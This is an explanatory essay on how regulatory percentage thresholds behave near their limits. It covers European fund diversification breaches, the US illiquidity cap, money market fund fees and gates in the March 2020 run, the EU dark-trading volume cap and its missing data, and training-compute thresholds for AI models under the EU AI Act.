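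European law applies its limits continuously and makes allowance for the cause of a breach. *Directive 2009/65/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) governs UCITS, the standard type of European retail fund. Article 52 caps securities from one issuer at 5% of the fund. Member states may raise this cap to 10% if the holdings that each exceed 5% total no more than 40% of the fund. Managers call this the 5/10/40 rule.

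A modest rise in the value of a small holding can breach the 40% limit. Suppose a fund has four holdings of 9% each, which add up to 36%, and many smaller ones, including one at 4.8%. If that small holding rises in value by 5%, it passes 5% of the fund, and its entire weight counts towards the limit. The total counted then rises from 36% to about 41%.

Article 57 covers breaches for reasons beyond the fund's control. The manager must make correction a "priority objective" of the fund's sales, taking account of the investors' interests, but the directive sets no deadline. It also lets member states exempt a new fund from the diversification limits for its first six months, because a fund with little money can't diversify widely at the start.

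An open-ended cure period works better than a fixed deadline in a falling market, because buyers who know when a fund must sell can wait until then. But a manager who likes the stock can use the open-ended period to justify a long delay, so national regulators have to decide how much delay they will accept. In Luxembourg, a major centre for European funds, the financial regulator, the CSSF (2024), replaced its 2002 guidance with a new circular that took effect in January 2025. Mondaq's *Reform of Circular 02/77 on NAV calculation errors and investment breaches* explains that a fund doesn't have to report a passive breach but must correct it within a reasonable period. The fund must report an active breach and act without delay, according to Ganado Advocates' *Reform of Circular CSSF 02/77 on NAV calculation errors and investment breaches*. The regulator's tolerance for small errors in a fund's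 price does not apply to active breaches, so one at 10.01% counts as much as one at 12%.

The cause of a breach therefore matters more than its size, and the cause is not always obvious. The accounting firm EY notes that Luxembourg also treats a failure to act as an active breach if the manager could have foreseen and avoided the problem. If the rest of the portfolio is flat, a stock at 9.9% needs to rise only about 1.1% to cross 10%, which is an ordinary day's movement. A manager who bought up to 9.9% could argue that the market caused the breach, and the regulator could reply that anyone would have expected it. A large new investment in the fund raises a similar question, because it can leave more than 20% of the fund in cash at one bank, above a separate UCITS cap on deposits, before the manager has had time to invest it. The CSSF discusses that cap in its published answers on the circular,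 under the question of which breaches are active.

Managers can protect themselves against breaches with a guard band, sized here for price movements instead of measurement error. A fund with a 10% cap would have to stop buying a stock at about 8.5% of the portfolio to stay within the cap if that stock rose 20% while the rest stayed flat.

Daily monitoring adds little work for most UCITS, because they already value their holdings to calculate the price at which investors enter and leave the fund. Outsiders can also check the percentages fairly easily, because market prices are public and European law requires a separate depositary, usually a bank, to hold the assets or keep records of them. It is harder to verify why a fund exceeded a limit, which takes trading records and some judgement.

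### Letting the fund decide what is illiquid

The American liquidity rule, Rule 22e-4, covers open-ended funds other than money market funds. It forbids a fund to buy an illiquid investment if the purchase would leave more than 15% of its net assets in such investments. This cap is tested at purchase, but the rule also imposes duties when a fund drifts over it. eCFR's *Liquidity risk management programs* requires the staff who run the fund's liquidity programme to report to the board of directors within one business day, explaining the causes and how the fund will return to 15% within a reasonable period. If the fund is still over the cap after 30 days, the board, including a majority of its independent directors, must assess whether the plan is still in the fund's best interest, and must do so again every 30 days. The board can keep approving the plan, so the rule sets no fixed deadline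 for selling.

The fund must also file a confidential report with the SEC within one business day, according to National Law Review's *SEC Issues Final Rule on Investment Company Liquidity Risk Management*.

Withdrawals are the most likely reason a fund crosses the limit. A $1 billion fund with $120 million in illiquid assets has an illiquid share of 12%. If investors withdraw $250 million and the manager pays them from liquid assets, the same $120 million becomes 16% of the fund.

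The percentage, however, depends on the fund's own judgement. An investment is illiquid if the fund "reasonably expects" that it could not sell the investment within seven calendar days in current market conditions without significantly changing its market value. The fund must sort every investment into one of four categories, from highly liquid to illiquid, and review the classifications at least monthly. Stradley Ronon (2018), an American law firm, calls this sorting the most controversial part of the rule.

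Whether a holding counts as liquid can depend on how much the fund assumes it will sell. Suppose a fund owns 2 million shares of a small company and could sell 20,000 a day without moving the price. It could sell 100,000 shares in a week, but selling the whole position would take 100 trading days. The rule requires funds to consider the sizes they would "reasonably anticipate trading", so a fund that expects to sell small amounts can classify the shares as liquid, while a fund that expects heavy withdrawals may not. Both could be acting honestly, but a fund near the 15% limit has a reason to assume small sales.

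Market conditions can also change which assets count as illiquid. If buyers for a type of bond disappear, a fund's illiquid share can rise from 5% to 20% in a day without any trade, withdrawal or change in recorded prices. The fund often has to estimate the value of such assets itself. A manager who is slow to write them down reports a higher illiquid share than one who is quick, so delaying write-downs makes a breach harder to hide.

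This is the most expensive of these rules to follow, because staff or data vendors must assess every holding, and it gives a supervisor the least to check the classifications against. The SEC receives them and can look for funds that place the same bond in different categories but, as with bank models, disagreement would not show which fund was wrong. The rule does not allow a fund's portfolio managers to be the only people who administer the programme.

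A fund that does not mainly hold highly liquid assets must also set its own minimum for such assets. It can't lower the minimum during a shortfall without the board's approval. If the shortfall lasts more than seven days, the board must receive a plan for ending it.

### A public trigger for money market funds

Money market funds hold very short-term debt, and companies and households use them much like bank accounts. Prime funds lend mainly to banks and companies, for example by buying commercial paper, which is short-term company debt. In 2008 one prime fund lost money on Lehman Brothers, and investors then rushed to leave the others too. The SEC responded in 2010 by requiring money market funds to keep at least 30% of their assets in weekly liquid assets, meaning cash, Treasury securities and other assets that turn into cash within a week. A fund's weekly liquid assets are much easier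 to establish than illiquidity under Rule 22e-4, because they depend mostly on maturity dates.

The minimum applied only when a fund bought assets, so a fund that fell below 30% because of withdrawals broke no rule, though it could buy only weekly liquid assets until it recovered. In 2014 the SEC added a trigger at the same 30%, effective in 2016. If a non-government fund fell below that level, its board could charge departing investors a fee of up to 2% or close the fund to withdrawals (a "gate") for up to ten business days in any 90-day period. Below 10%, a 1% fee applied unless the board decided against it. Every fund had to publish its percentage of weekly liquid assets on its website each day.

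The SEC hoped that fees and gates would give panicking investors time to calm down. Two of the five commissioners voted against the reform, including Kara Stein, who warned that gates "could actually increase an investor's incentive to redeem".

A $10 billion fund with 40% in weekly liquid assets illustrates her argument. If the fund pays withdrawals from those assets, withdrawals of about $1.43 billion leave it with $2.57 billion of liquid assets out of $8.57 billion, which is 30%. An investor who expects 15% of the money to leave therefore has a reason to leave first. For a company treasurer with $100 million in the fund and a yield of 1.5% a year, leaving two weeks early costs about $58,000 in interest, while staying risks a fee of up to $2 million. Leaving is cheaper on average if the chance of the full fee is above about 3%, even ignoring the risk of being unable to pay wages while a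 gate is closed. Each withdrawal also brings the fund closer to 30%, which gives the remaining investors more reason to leave.

### The run of March 2020

The pandemic provided a test of this argument. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), four economists at the Federal Reserve Board, studied prime funds for institutional investors in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*. These funds lost $96 billion, about 30% of their assets, in the two weeks from 9 March 2020. The economists compared those two weeks with the month before. They related each fund's daily flows to the latest weekly liquid percentage that investors could see, allowing for the fund's yield, costs, size, age, holdings and links to a bank.

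In the quiet month, a fund's percentage of weekly liquid assets had no detectable effect on outflows. During the crisis, a fund with 6.5 points less in weekly liquid assets (one standard deviation) lost an extra 0.9% of its assets per day, about a third of the average daily outflow. The effect was stronger near the limit. Among funds at or below 40%, the same difference was associated with about 2 percentage points of extra daily outflow, a third more than among funds above 50%.

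A low percentage also means that a fund has less cash, which could frighten investors even without a rule. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first looked at daily liquid assets, which funds also published. These assets turn into cash within a day, so they should matter more to someone who fears not being paid, but no fee or gate depended on them. Their level had no significant effect on withdrawals. Li and colleagues also looked at the 2008 run, when institutional prime funds lost a similar share of assets in a similar time but no gates existed. The link between liquidity and outflows was about a seventh as strong, and it did not strengthen at lower levels of liquidity.

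The comparison with 2008 is the less convincing of the two because nobody published weekly liquid assets then. The economists had to approximate them from weekly data on holdings, and a rough measure tends to make any relationship look weaker. The result for daily liquid assets does not have this problem. Withdrawals might have been lowering liquidity instead of the reverse, so the economists also used the amount of debt each fund held that was due to mature during the crisis, which the fund had decided by the end of February. Funds that had higher liquidity because more of this debt was maturing still lost less money.

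All the institutional prime funds were under the same trigger, so no unaffected group shows how large the run would have been without it. The SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) reports that public institutional prime funds lost about 30% of their assets, while prime funds that asset managers run privately, partly to hold the cash of their own other funds, lost about 6%. Investors who belong to the same group have less reason to try to redeem before one another. The SEC also found that some funds with plenty of liquid assets had large outflows, and that some investors redeemed simply because they needed cash. There is good evidence that the trigger made the run worse, but the size of its effect is unknown.

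Fund managers also reacted to the 30% threshold. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses SEC Amendments to Rules Governing Money Market Funds* (2023), points out that funds were free to pay investors from their liquid assets and generally had plenty. But using them would have moved the published figure towards 30%. According to the SEC, this gave managers a reason to sell longer-term debt instead, in markets that had almost stopped working. Some fund companies disputed that their sales were a significant cause of the wider trouble. One estimated that removing the trigger would free an extra 30% of a fund's assets for use in a crisis, because the trigger had made managers afraid to use that reserve.

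Only one fund, managed by Northern Trust, fell below the threshold, reaching 27%. It imposed neither a fee nor a gate, investors kept withdrawing money, and in July it decided to close. The run slowed after the Federal Reserve began lending to banks on 23 March so that they could buy assets from the funds.

Better measurement would not have prevented any of this, because the weekly liquid percentage was already public, simple to count and at most a couple of days old, which helped investors see the trigger coming. Li and colleagues think that daily publication may have amplified the run, although investors did not react to daily liquid assets, which suggests that publication alone does not start a run. The confidential reports under the 15% rule give investors no such signal.

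### Replacing the trigger

In 2023 the SEC abolished the gates and cut the link between fees and weekly liquid assets. It also raised the minimum holdings to 25% in daily and 50% in weekly liquid assets. Funds therefore have more cash available and less reason to avoid using it. Institutional prime and tax-exempt funds must instead charge departing investors a fee on days when net withdrawals exceed 5% of the fund. The fee passes on the cost of raising the cash, and the fund need not charge it if that cost is below one basis point (a hundredth of a percent), according to JD Supra. The board of any non-government fund may also charge a fee whenever it judges this to be in the fund's interest.

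The 5% figure is still a threshold, but the SEC chose a quantity that investors would find harder to predict. A fund's liquid assets change gradually, so investors can estimate today's level from yesterday's. Withdrawals are harder to estimate this way because they depend each day on separate decisions by many investors who cannot see one another's orders.

The difference is smaller in a panic. Public institutional prime funds lost about 20% of their assets in the worst week of March 2020, or roughly 4% per business day, so their investors could have guessed that a 5% day was close. They would have had less reason to fear it, because the new fee reflects the cost of leaving and nobody loses access to their money. The SEC kept one predictable trigger despite requests to drop it. A fund whose weekly liquid assets fall below 10% may permanently stop withdrawals if its board has decided to close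 the fund.

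## The European cap on dark trading and its missing data

The European Union's cap on dark trading applies to a percentage that depends on trading at every venue in the EU. No single firm can calculate that percentage, whereas a fund can calculate its own percentages every evening from its records.

Stock exchanges normally publish the prices and sizes of the orders waiting on their books, and traders call such markets "lit". In dark trading, the orders are not published, and the public learns of a trade only after it has happened. Investors with a lot to sell like this because buyers who saw the whole order would lower their bids. A typical dark pool takes its price from an exchange. If the best bid there is €10.00 and the best offer is €10.02, the pool matches buyers and sellers at €10.01, and both get a slightly better price than they would have on the exchange.

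A dark pool uses the exchange's prices but adds no orders that help to set them. The EU's securities regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), gives this as the reason for limiting dark trading in its *MiFID II/MiFIR Review Report* (2020). If most trading moved to dark pools, the few orders left on exchanges would set the price for everyone.

### Two caps and a suspension

The cap came with MiFID II, a package of EU securities law that took effect on 3 January 2018. It covered trades under two exemptions from the duty to publish orders. The reference price waiver lets dark pools match orders at the midpoint, and the negotiated trade waiver covers deals that two parties agree privately and then formalise on a venue. Trades under the separate waiver for very large orders did not count towards the cap.

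*Article 5 Volume Cap Mechanism* (2014) set two limits for each share. Over the previous twelve months, trades under the waivers on any one venue could not exceed 4% of all trading in that share on EU venues, and trades under the waivers on all venues together could not exceed 8%. This "double volume cap" worked in a monthly cycle:

1. Venues reported their total and dark trading in each share every two weeks.
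2. ESMA published the percentages within five working days of the end of the month.
3. National regulators then had two working days to suspend the waivers for any share over a limit. A 4% breach closed dark trading in the share on that venue, and an 8% breach closed it across the EU.
4. The suspension lasted six months.

Because the ratio covers twelve months of trading, a suspension also lowers it. Suppose 9% of the trading in a share is normally dark and its total volume is steady. After six months with no dark trading, the twelve-month figure is 4.5%. If dark trading returns to 9% when the suspension ends, the twelve-month figure will not pass the 8% cap for another eleven months.

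### A ratio that needs every venue's report

A dark pool knows its own trading volume. To calculate its percentage for the 4% cap, it also needs the total volume on every other venue, and for the 8% cap it needs their dark volume as well. In principle it could add up the trades that all venues publish afterwards. But according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/791* (2024), no firm had applied to run a combined EU feed of trades, partly because venues' data were too inconsistent to merge at a reasonable cost. The original rule still required each venue to ensure that it stayed within 4% "under any circumstances".

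A venue can also exceed a cap without changing its own trading. If €75 million of a share's €1,000 million in trading is dark, the ratio is 7.5%. If lit trading then falls by a tenth, the ratio rises to about 8.3%. This is a passive breach, much like those that changes in market prices cause in funds.

Missing reports distort the ratio in either direction. Suppose a share trades on four venues, with these volumes over twelve months:

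| Venue | All trading (€ million) | Dark trading (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange A | 700 | 10 |
| Exchange B | 200 | 0 |
| Dark pool C | 38 | 38 |
| Platform D | 62 | 22 |
| Total | 1,000 | 70 |

The true ratio is 7.0% and pool C's is 3.8%, so the stock is within both caps. If exchange B fails to report, the total falls to €800 million while dark trading stays at €70 million. The ratio rises to 8.75% and pool C's to 4.75%. Both now exceed their caps, so all three venues with dark trading would have to stop it for six months because a fourth venue, exchange B, did not report.

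Missing data can just as easily hide a breach. If exchange A had €30 million of dark trading instead of €10 million, the true ratio would be 9%, a breach, but without pool C's report the calculated ratio would be 52/962, or 5.4%. Leaving out a venue raises the ratio if the dark share of its trading is below the average, and lowers it if the share is above. An exchange that competes with dark pools could therefore hurt them by reporting late, and a dark pool could protect itself the same way.

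Regulators can sometimes prove a breach from incomplete data, but only if they know an upper limit on the missing amount. With €70 million of known dark trading, a breach is certain only if total trading was below €875 million. Since A, C and D account for €800 million, ESMA would have to know that B traded less than €75 million.

### January 2018

ESMA opened its reporting system in October 2017. The first twelve-month period ended on 31 December, and venues had until the evening of 5 January to deliver their figures. On 9 January, ESMA (2018) announced that it would not publish the results. It had expected data on about 30,000 instruments (shares, exchange-traded funds and similar securities). 75% of venues had sent files, but ESMA had a full year of data from every relevant venue for only about 650 instruments, or 2%.

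Three quarters of the files produced so few usable ratios because each ratio needs complete data from every venue that trades the share. If each venue had an independent 75% chance of delivering a full year of data, a share traded on one venue would have complete data 75% of the time, a share on five venues 24% of the time, and a share on ten venues 6% of the time. The actual result was worse because many files covered only part of the year. The 650 instruments with complete data were also not a random sample. They were relatively illiquid and had little dark trading, so the caps would have applied mostly where they did not matter.

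ESMA acknowledged that the law required the caps to apply from January, but it postponed publication until March because it judged that suspensions based on such partial data would treat some markets unfairly. It blamed the venues for delivering incomplete data, while accepting that they had had little time. WatersTechnology's *Venues Deny Esma Accusations over Volume Cap Delay* reported that the venues rejected this. Cboe Europe, a large venue operator, said it had sent everything ESMA required to the British regulator on time, according to Markets Media's *Auctions, Blocks To Rise Despite Dark Cap Delay* (2018). Both accounts may be true, since ESMA also needed data from the other venues where a share traded. Reports sent through national regulators could also have been lost at that extra step.

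ESMA at first suggested that it would still apply the caps in full from January. Barnes (2018), in *Dark trading limits to apply from March after reporting failures*, confirmed that ESMA would not apply them retroactively, so dark trading had no effective limit for more than two months.

ESMA published the first figures on 7 March. Its *MiFID II* (2018) reports 727 instruments over the 8% cap in the January calculation and 633 in the February one, but only 17 and 10 over the 4% cap. The suspensions began on 12 March. Christian Voigt of Fidessa, a trading software company, had expected the caps to catch only a few stocks. In A-Team Insight's *ESMA Publishes Double Volume Cap Data* (2018), he counted 755 instruments across the two months. ESMA classed 685 of them as liquid, about 35% of all liquid instruments.

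The data were still incomplete. For illiquid shares, ESMA published a result only if it had received every report. For liquid shares, it accepted some gaps where it considered the data good enough to show an actual breach. Even so, it covered only 85% of liquid shares for January and 83% for February. About one liquid share in six therefore had no published ratio, and dark trading in it could not be suspended, however much there was.

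### Corrections after the event

Late reports kept changing earlier results. In July 2018, corrected files from some venues showed that ESMA had been wrong about breaches in 13 instruments, and regulators had to lift the suspensions, according to Markets Media's *ESMA Updates Double Volume Caps* (2018). The venues could not recover the trades they had lost during the suspensions. In August, ESMA's *Errata Double Volume Cap data* (2018) removed 13 instruments from the suspension list because they had not been trading for a full twelve months. Four years later, after one reporter corrected its data, ESMA (2022) reran the calculation for five instruments whose suspensions were being lifted by mistake.

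ESMA's main tool against missing data was to publicise how complete each venue's reports were. ESMA (2018) announced two measures for this. One is the proportion of expected reports that arrived. A venue that misses a fortnight of reports for one share scores the same as a venue that misses a fortnight for a thousand shares, so the second measure takes account of the number of incomplete instruments. The first results named Goldman Sachs's Sigma X auction book as the worst case for liquid shares, with 11 incomplete, according to The TRADE's *Goldman Sachs, Liquidnet and Bloomberg called out*. The measures can show that a report is missing, but not that it is wrong. ESMA's *Double Volume Cap Mechanism* states that the regulator has to rely on the venues and national authorities for accuracy.

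The law also required ESMA to publish an extra mid-month report as an early warning when dark trading's share passed 3.75% on one venue or 7.75% across the EU. ESMA did not publish these reports, which would have been the nearest equivalent to the amber zone for bank trading models.

### Where the trading went

*DVC mechanism* (Guagliano, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2020), an ESMA working paper, followed 608 shares that were under an EU-wide suspension from March to September 2018. In January, dark trading under the two waivers made up more than 8% of their volume on trading venues, and it fell to zero during the suspension. Meanwhile, the share of frequent batch auctions rose from 0.7% to over 4% by August. These auctions collect orders for a few milliseconds and execute them at a single price, so other traders see very little before the trade. They do not use the two waivers, so the caps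 did not count them. When the suspensions ended in September, dark trading returned to almost 4% within the month and the auctions' share fell to 3%.

That reversal is good evidence that the suspensions caused the move. In the 20,340 shares that never had a suspension, dark trading stayed at around 4% and trading in the auctions rose only from under 0.4% to about 1.3%. In November 2018 ESMA asked market participants whether traders were using the auctions to get around the cap. It later chose to focus on how little information the auctions showed in advance and how they set prices.

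Guagliano and colleagues also estimate that turnover on lit markets rose by about 10% for suspended shares relative to other shares, and that trading there generally became easier and cheaper. I doubt that diverted dark trading explains all of the 10%. Lit markets already handled about 91% of these shares' volume on venues, so even if every dark trade had moved there, turnover would have risen by only about 9%, and a good part went to the auctions instead. *Quasi-Dark Trading* (Johann, Putniņš and colleagues, 2019) found that the bans pushed volume into periodic auctions and internalisers, which are banks and brokers that fill customers' orders from their own holdings. The ESMA economists report that the study found only a marginal gain for lit markets. The ESMA volume data left out internalisers, so they do not capture this part of the shift.

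It is also unclear how much dark trading just over 8% of a stock's turnover harms prices. Guagliano and colleagues cite one study that finds damage above about 10%, and another, of the British market, that finds it starts somewhere between 10% and 17%. Britain dropped its caps after leaving the EU, and dark trading there has peaked at around 13% of monthly volume on exchange, according to The TRADE's *The dark trading debacle*. Dark trading at 8.1% is therefore probably no worse for prices than at 7.9%, but under the double cap a stock at 8.1% lost all trading under the two waivers for six months.

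### One cap and a different source of data

ESMA proposed dropping the 4% cap in 2020, and the 2024 revision did so. The legislators' reason was that a suspension on one venue left the others free to continue until the EU-wide cap was reached, which made monitoring and enforcement more complex. They wanted a simpler rule that was still effective. ESMA has published the new text, which compares with the old one as follows:

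| | Double cap | Single cap |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 4% per venue and 8% across the EU | 7% across the EU |
| Trades counted | Reference price and negotiated trade waivers | Reference price waiver only |
| Results | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Suspension | Six months, ordered by national regulators | Three months, applied by the venues |
| Period | March 2018 to September 2025 | From 29 September 2025 |

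The lower cap does not always make the rule stricter. A share with 5% of its trading under the reference price waiver and 4% under the negotiated trade waiver breached the old rule, which counted both, for a total of 9%. The new rule counts only the 5% under the reference price waiver, so the share is within the cap.

The new text also makes the denominator less clear, because it refers to total trading "in the Union" without the old words "on all trading venues". In October 2018 about a fifth of equity trading took place away from venues, through internalisers or private deals. If the denominator included this off-venue trading, a dark share of 8% of venue trading would count as about 6.4% and satisfy the cap. ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification (new ITS), on the volume cap* (2025) keeps the old meaning, because the legislators intended to keep the cap effective.

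ESMA still calculates the ratios, but it no longer needs the venues' special reports. Investment firms already have to report their transactions to regulators, and ESMA tested whether it could calculate the ratios from those records. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/392* (2026) gives the positive results and the wish to cut reporting costs as reasons for abolishing the venues' reports. The figures now come mainly from the venues' customers, who may also want dark trading to continue. But each customer supplies only a small part of the total, so a single missing report should usually distort the ratio less than a missing venue would.

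ESMA's *Volume Cap Mechanism* discloses that calculations for the new cap still leave out data from some reporters because of "significant data issues", which ESMA is working with them and national regulators to correct. These omissions can move a share's ratio up or down, as a missing venue did in 2018. If ESMA learns between quarterly publications that a serious data error affected the results, it can issue an extra list and have the venues lift a suspension early.

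## Training compute thresholds in European and American law

The European Union and California attach legal duties to the amount of computation used to train an AI model, although one company has all the data. The developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, and it usually keeps those facts from competitors. ESMA has the opposite difficulty, because it can calculate a share's dark-trading ratio only after many firms have reported their trades.

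### What training compute measures

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next piece of a text. To train it, the developer runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens (short words or parts of longer ones), compares each prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This requires multiplying and adding numbers with decimal points. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations. Training the largest models takes more than 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

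Most of this computation has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which the model learns general abilities from a vast quantity of text. In post-training, the developer improves particular skills. It may fine-tune the model on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts.

Legislators wanted to identify the most capable models before release. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but its developer can estimate its training compute while planning the run. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give this as one of several reasons to prefer compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre. Compute also tracks cost, so the rules fall on well-funded companies, and outsiders can in principle check it without seeing the model's design. Most importantly, compute correlates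 with capability. Across 231 language models, those with more training compute were better at predicting text.

The link between training compute and capability is looser for particular tasks. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training on high-quality machine-generated data raised a small model's accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute. Developers also keep finding more efficient training methods, so 10^25 FLOP produces a better model each year.

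The compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. The study's projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. It recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

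### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says it normally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Commission based this threshold on eight models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

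The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Such a model counts as a model with systemic risk, and its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and hacking. The threshold triggers these duties but does not limit how large a model a company may train.

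The threshold only creates a presumption, so a provider above it can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider must supply the evidence and comply with the duties until the Commission agrees, and it cannot cite its own safeguards as a reason for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold using other criteria, such as capabilities. A wrong compute figure near 10^25 therefore does less damage than a wrong figure near a bank's minimum capital ratio, provided that the Commission learns about the model.

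These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

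Kaplow and Shavell's deterrence condition can be used to estimate how likely detection must be for these fines to deter false declarations. Suppose a provider could save €6 million in compliance costs by declaring a figure below the threshold. If its turnover is €2 billion, the largest fine is €60 million, and the chance of detection has to exceed 10%. If its turnover is €100 million, the largest fine is €15 million, and the chance has to exceed 40%.

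#### Models that another company modifies

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the further training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model carries systemic risk, so does the modified one. Few modifications were that large in 2025, and the Commission expects the test to matter more later.

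If a company modifying a model does not know how much compute the original took and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead of a third of the original's compute. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For example, if the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk line, a company that knows the figure becomes a provider when its modification uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP, while one that cannot estimate it becomes a provider at about a ninetieth of that amount.

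The test also applies to each modification separately. If one company adds 30% to a model's training compute and another later adds a similar amount to the result, neither exceeds the one-third threshold, although the final model has had over 60% more training compute than the original. If the original provider did the same work, all of it would count towards the model's total.

### Two ways to estimate the total

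No meter on a chip records training compute, so the provider has to calculate it. An annex to the guidelines describes two methods and lets the provider choose. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the chips achieved on average.

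The architecture-based method ignores the chips and counts the operations that the training needs. For the usual kind of large language model it is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. The 6 comes from the two halves of each training step. To make a prediction, the model needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token, which is two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many, which is four.

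For example, the annex estimates 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters in models that use a fraction of their parameters for each token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, they got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

The hardware-based method is less settled because utilisation varies widely. A developer running 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) would perform about 2.56 × 10^25 operations at the chips' peak speed, which the Commission puts at 989 trillion FLOP per second each. In practice the chips are idle much of the time, until data arrives or other chips finish, and Erben and colleagues report that language model training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of the peak.

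| Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Position against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1 × 10^24 | Below |
| 35% | 9.0 × 10^24 | Below |
| 39% | 1.0 × 10^25 | At the line |
| 45% | 1.15 × 10^25 | Above |
| 60% | 1.54 × 10^25 | Above |

A developer that declares 35% utilization has no systemic-risk duties for its model, but if it declared 45% for the same chips and the same month, it would have to notify the Commission. Both are ordinary utilization rates. The annex's examples use 50%, which would put this model above the threshold.

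The other formula can help decide between them. If the model has 100 billion parameters, 35% utilisation corresponds to about 15 trillion training tokens and 45% to about 19 trillion, and the developer knows how many tokens it used. Before training, a plan that fixes the model and the amount of text gives the steadier estimate, because better utilisation only makes the run finish sooner. If the developer has instead booked the chips for a fixed month and will train on as much text as it can, better utilisation means more compute.

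A chip's speed also depends on how precisely it stores numbers. It can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision, so H has to match the number format the developer used. Developers often mix formats, and when different jobs share a chip, its logs do not show how the work was divided between them. Erben and colleagues suggest using the chip's peak speed for the smallest format in such cases, which may overstate the total.

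#### The error that the Commission accepts

A provider may use any method that, in its own best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It must record its assumptions and their uncertainty. A reported 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore correspond to a true value of up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 is compatible with a true value on either side of the threshold.

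The guidelines contain no guard band, so a provider compares its estimate directly with 10^25. Metrologists call this shared risk. If the 30% is an expanded uncertainty (two standard errors) and the errors are normal and unbiased, a provider reporting 9.0 × 10^24 has about a 23% chance of being over the threshold. A guard band based on the same 30% would require every provider with an estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 to notify. This would include some models that are actually below the threshold, but notifying is a much smaller burden than stopping a training run.

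The errors may well be biased, because the provider chooses the method and the inputs, and a lower figure saves it money. Erben and colleagues compared both methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They proposed requiring providers to report both estimates and using the geometric mean (the square root of their product). If the hardware-based method gives 1.2 × 10^25 and the architecture-based method gives 8.6 × 10^24, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the model exceeds the threshold. The Commission did not adopt this proposal, so a provider that believes the lower figure may report it alone.

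### Which computation counts

Estimates can also differ because companies count different activities. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of activities that count. The European Commission derives from this a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions.

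Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object to narrow counting because it gives companies a reason to move work into exempt activities. They would count everything the developer spends on a project, except free resources published by others and work that only reduces risks to society. Erben and colleagues' approach is closer to the Commission's. They count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's state at that point in training and would be of little use for another model.

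**Synthetic data** is training material generated by an AI model. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the compute spent on discarded samples. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, so generating 5 trillion tokens with a model that has 200 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold.

Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic text because it resembles human-written text and an auditor could hardly tell which model produced it. They acknowledge that the recital suggests including it.

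The Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, so a company could lower its total by publishing the data it has generated. Casper and colleagues noticed a similar problem with free resources in general. They suggest that regulators still count any that the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example in the previous six months.

The Commission's annex doesn't name **reinforcement learning**, but the general rule covers it because it changes the model's parameters. The main question is whether to count the compute used for the model's attempts at each task as well as for the updates that follow. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11, so a count of the training updates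 alone would have included less than 0.2% of the computation. All three approaches would count the attempts. The Commission excludes the compute for training helper models, such as the reward models that score the attempts, while Casper and colleagues would include it.

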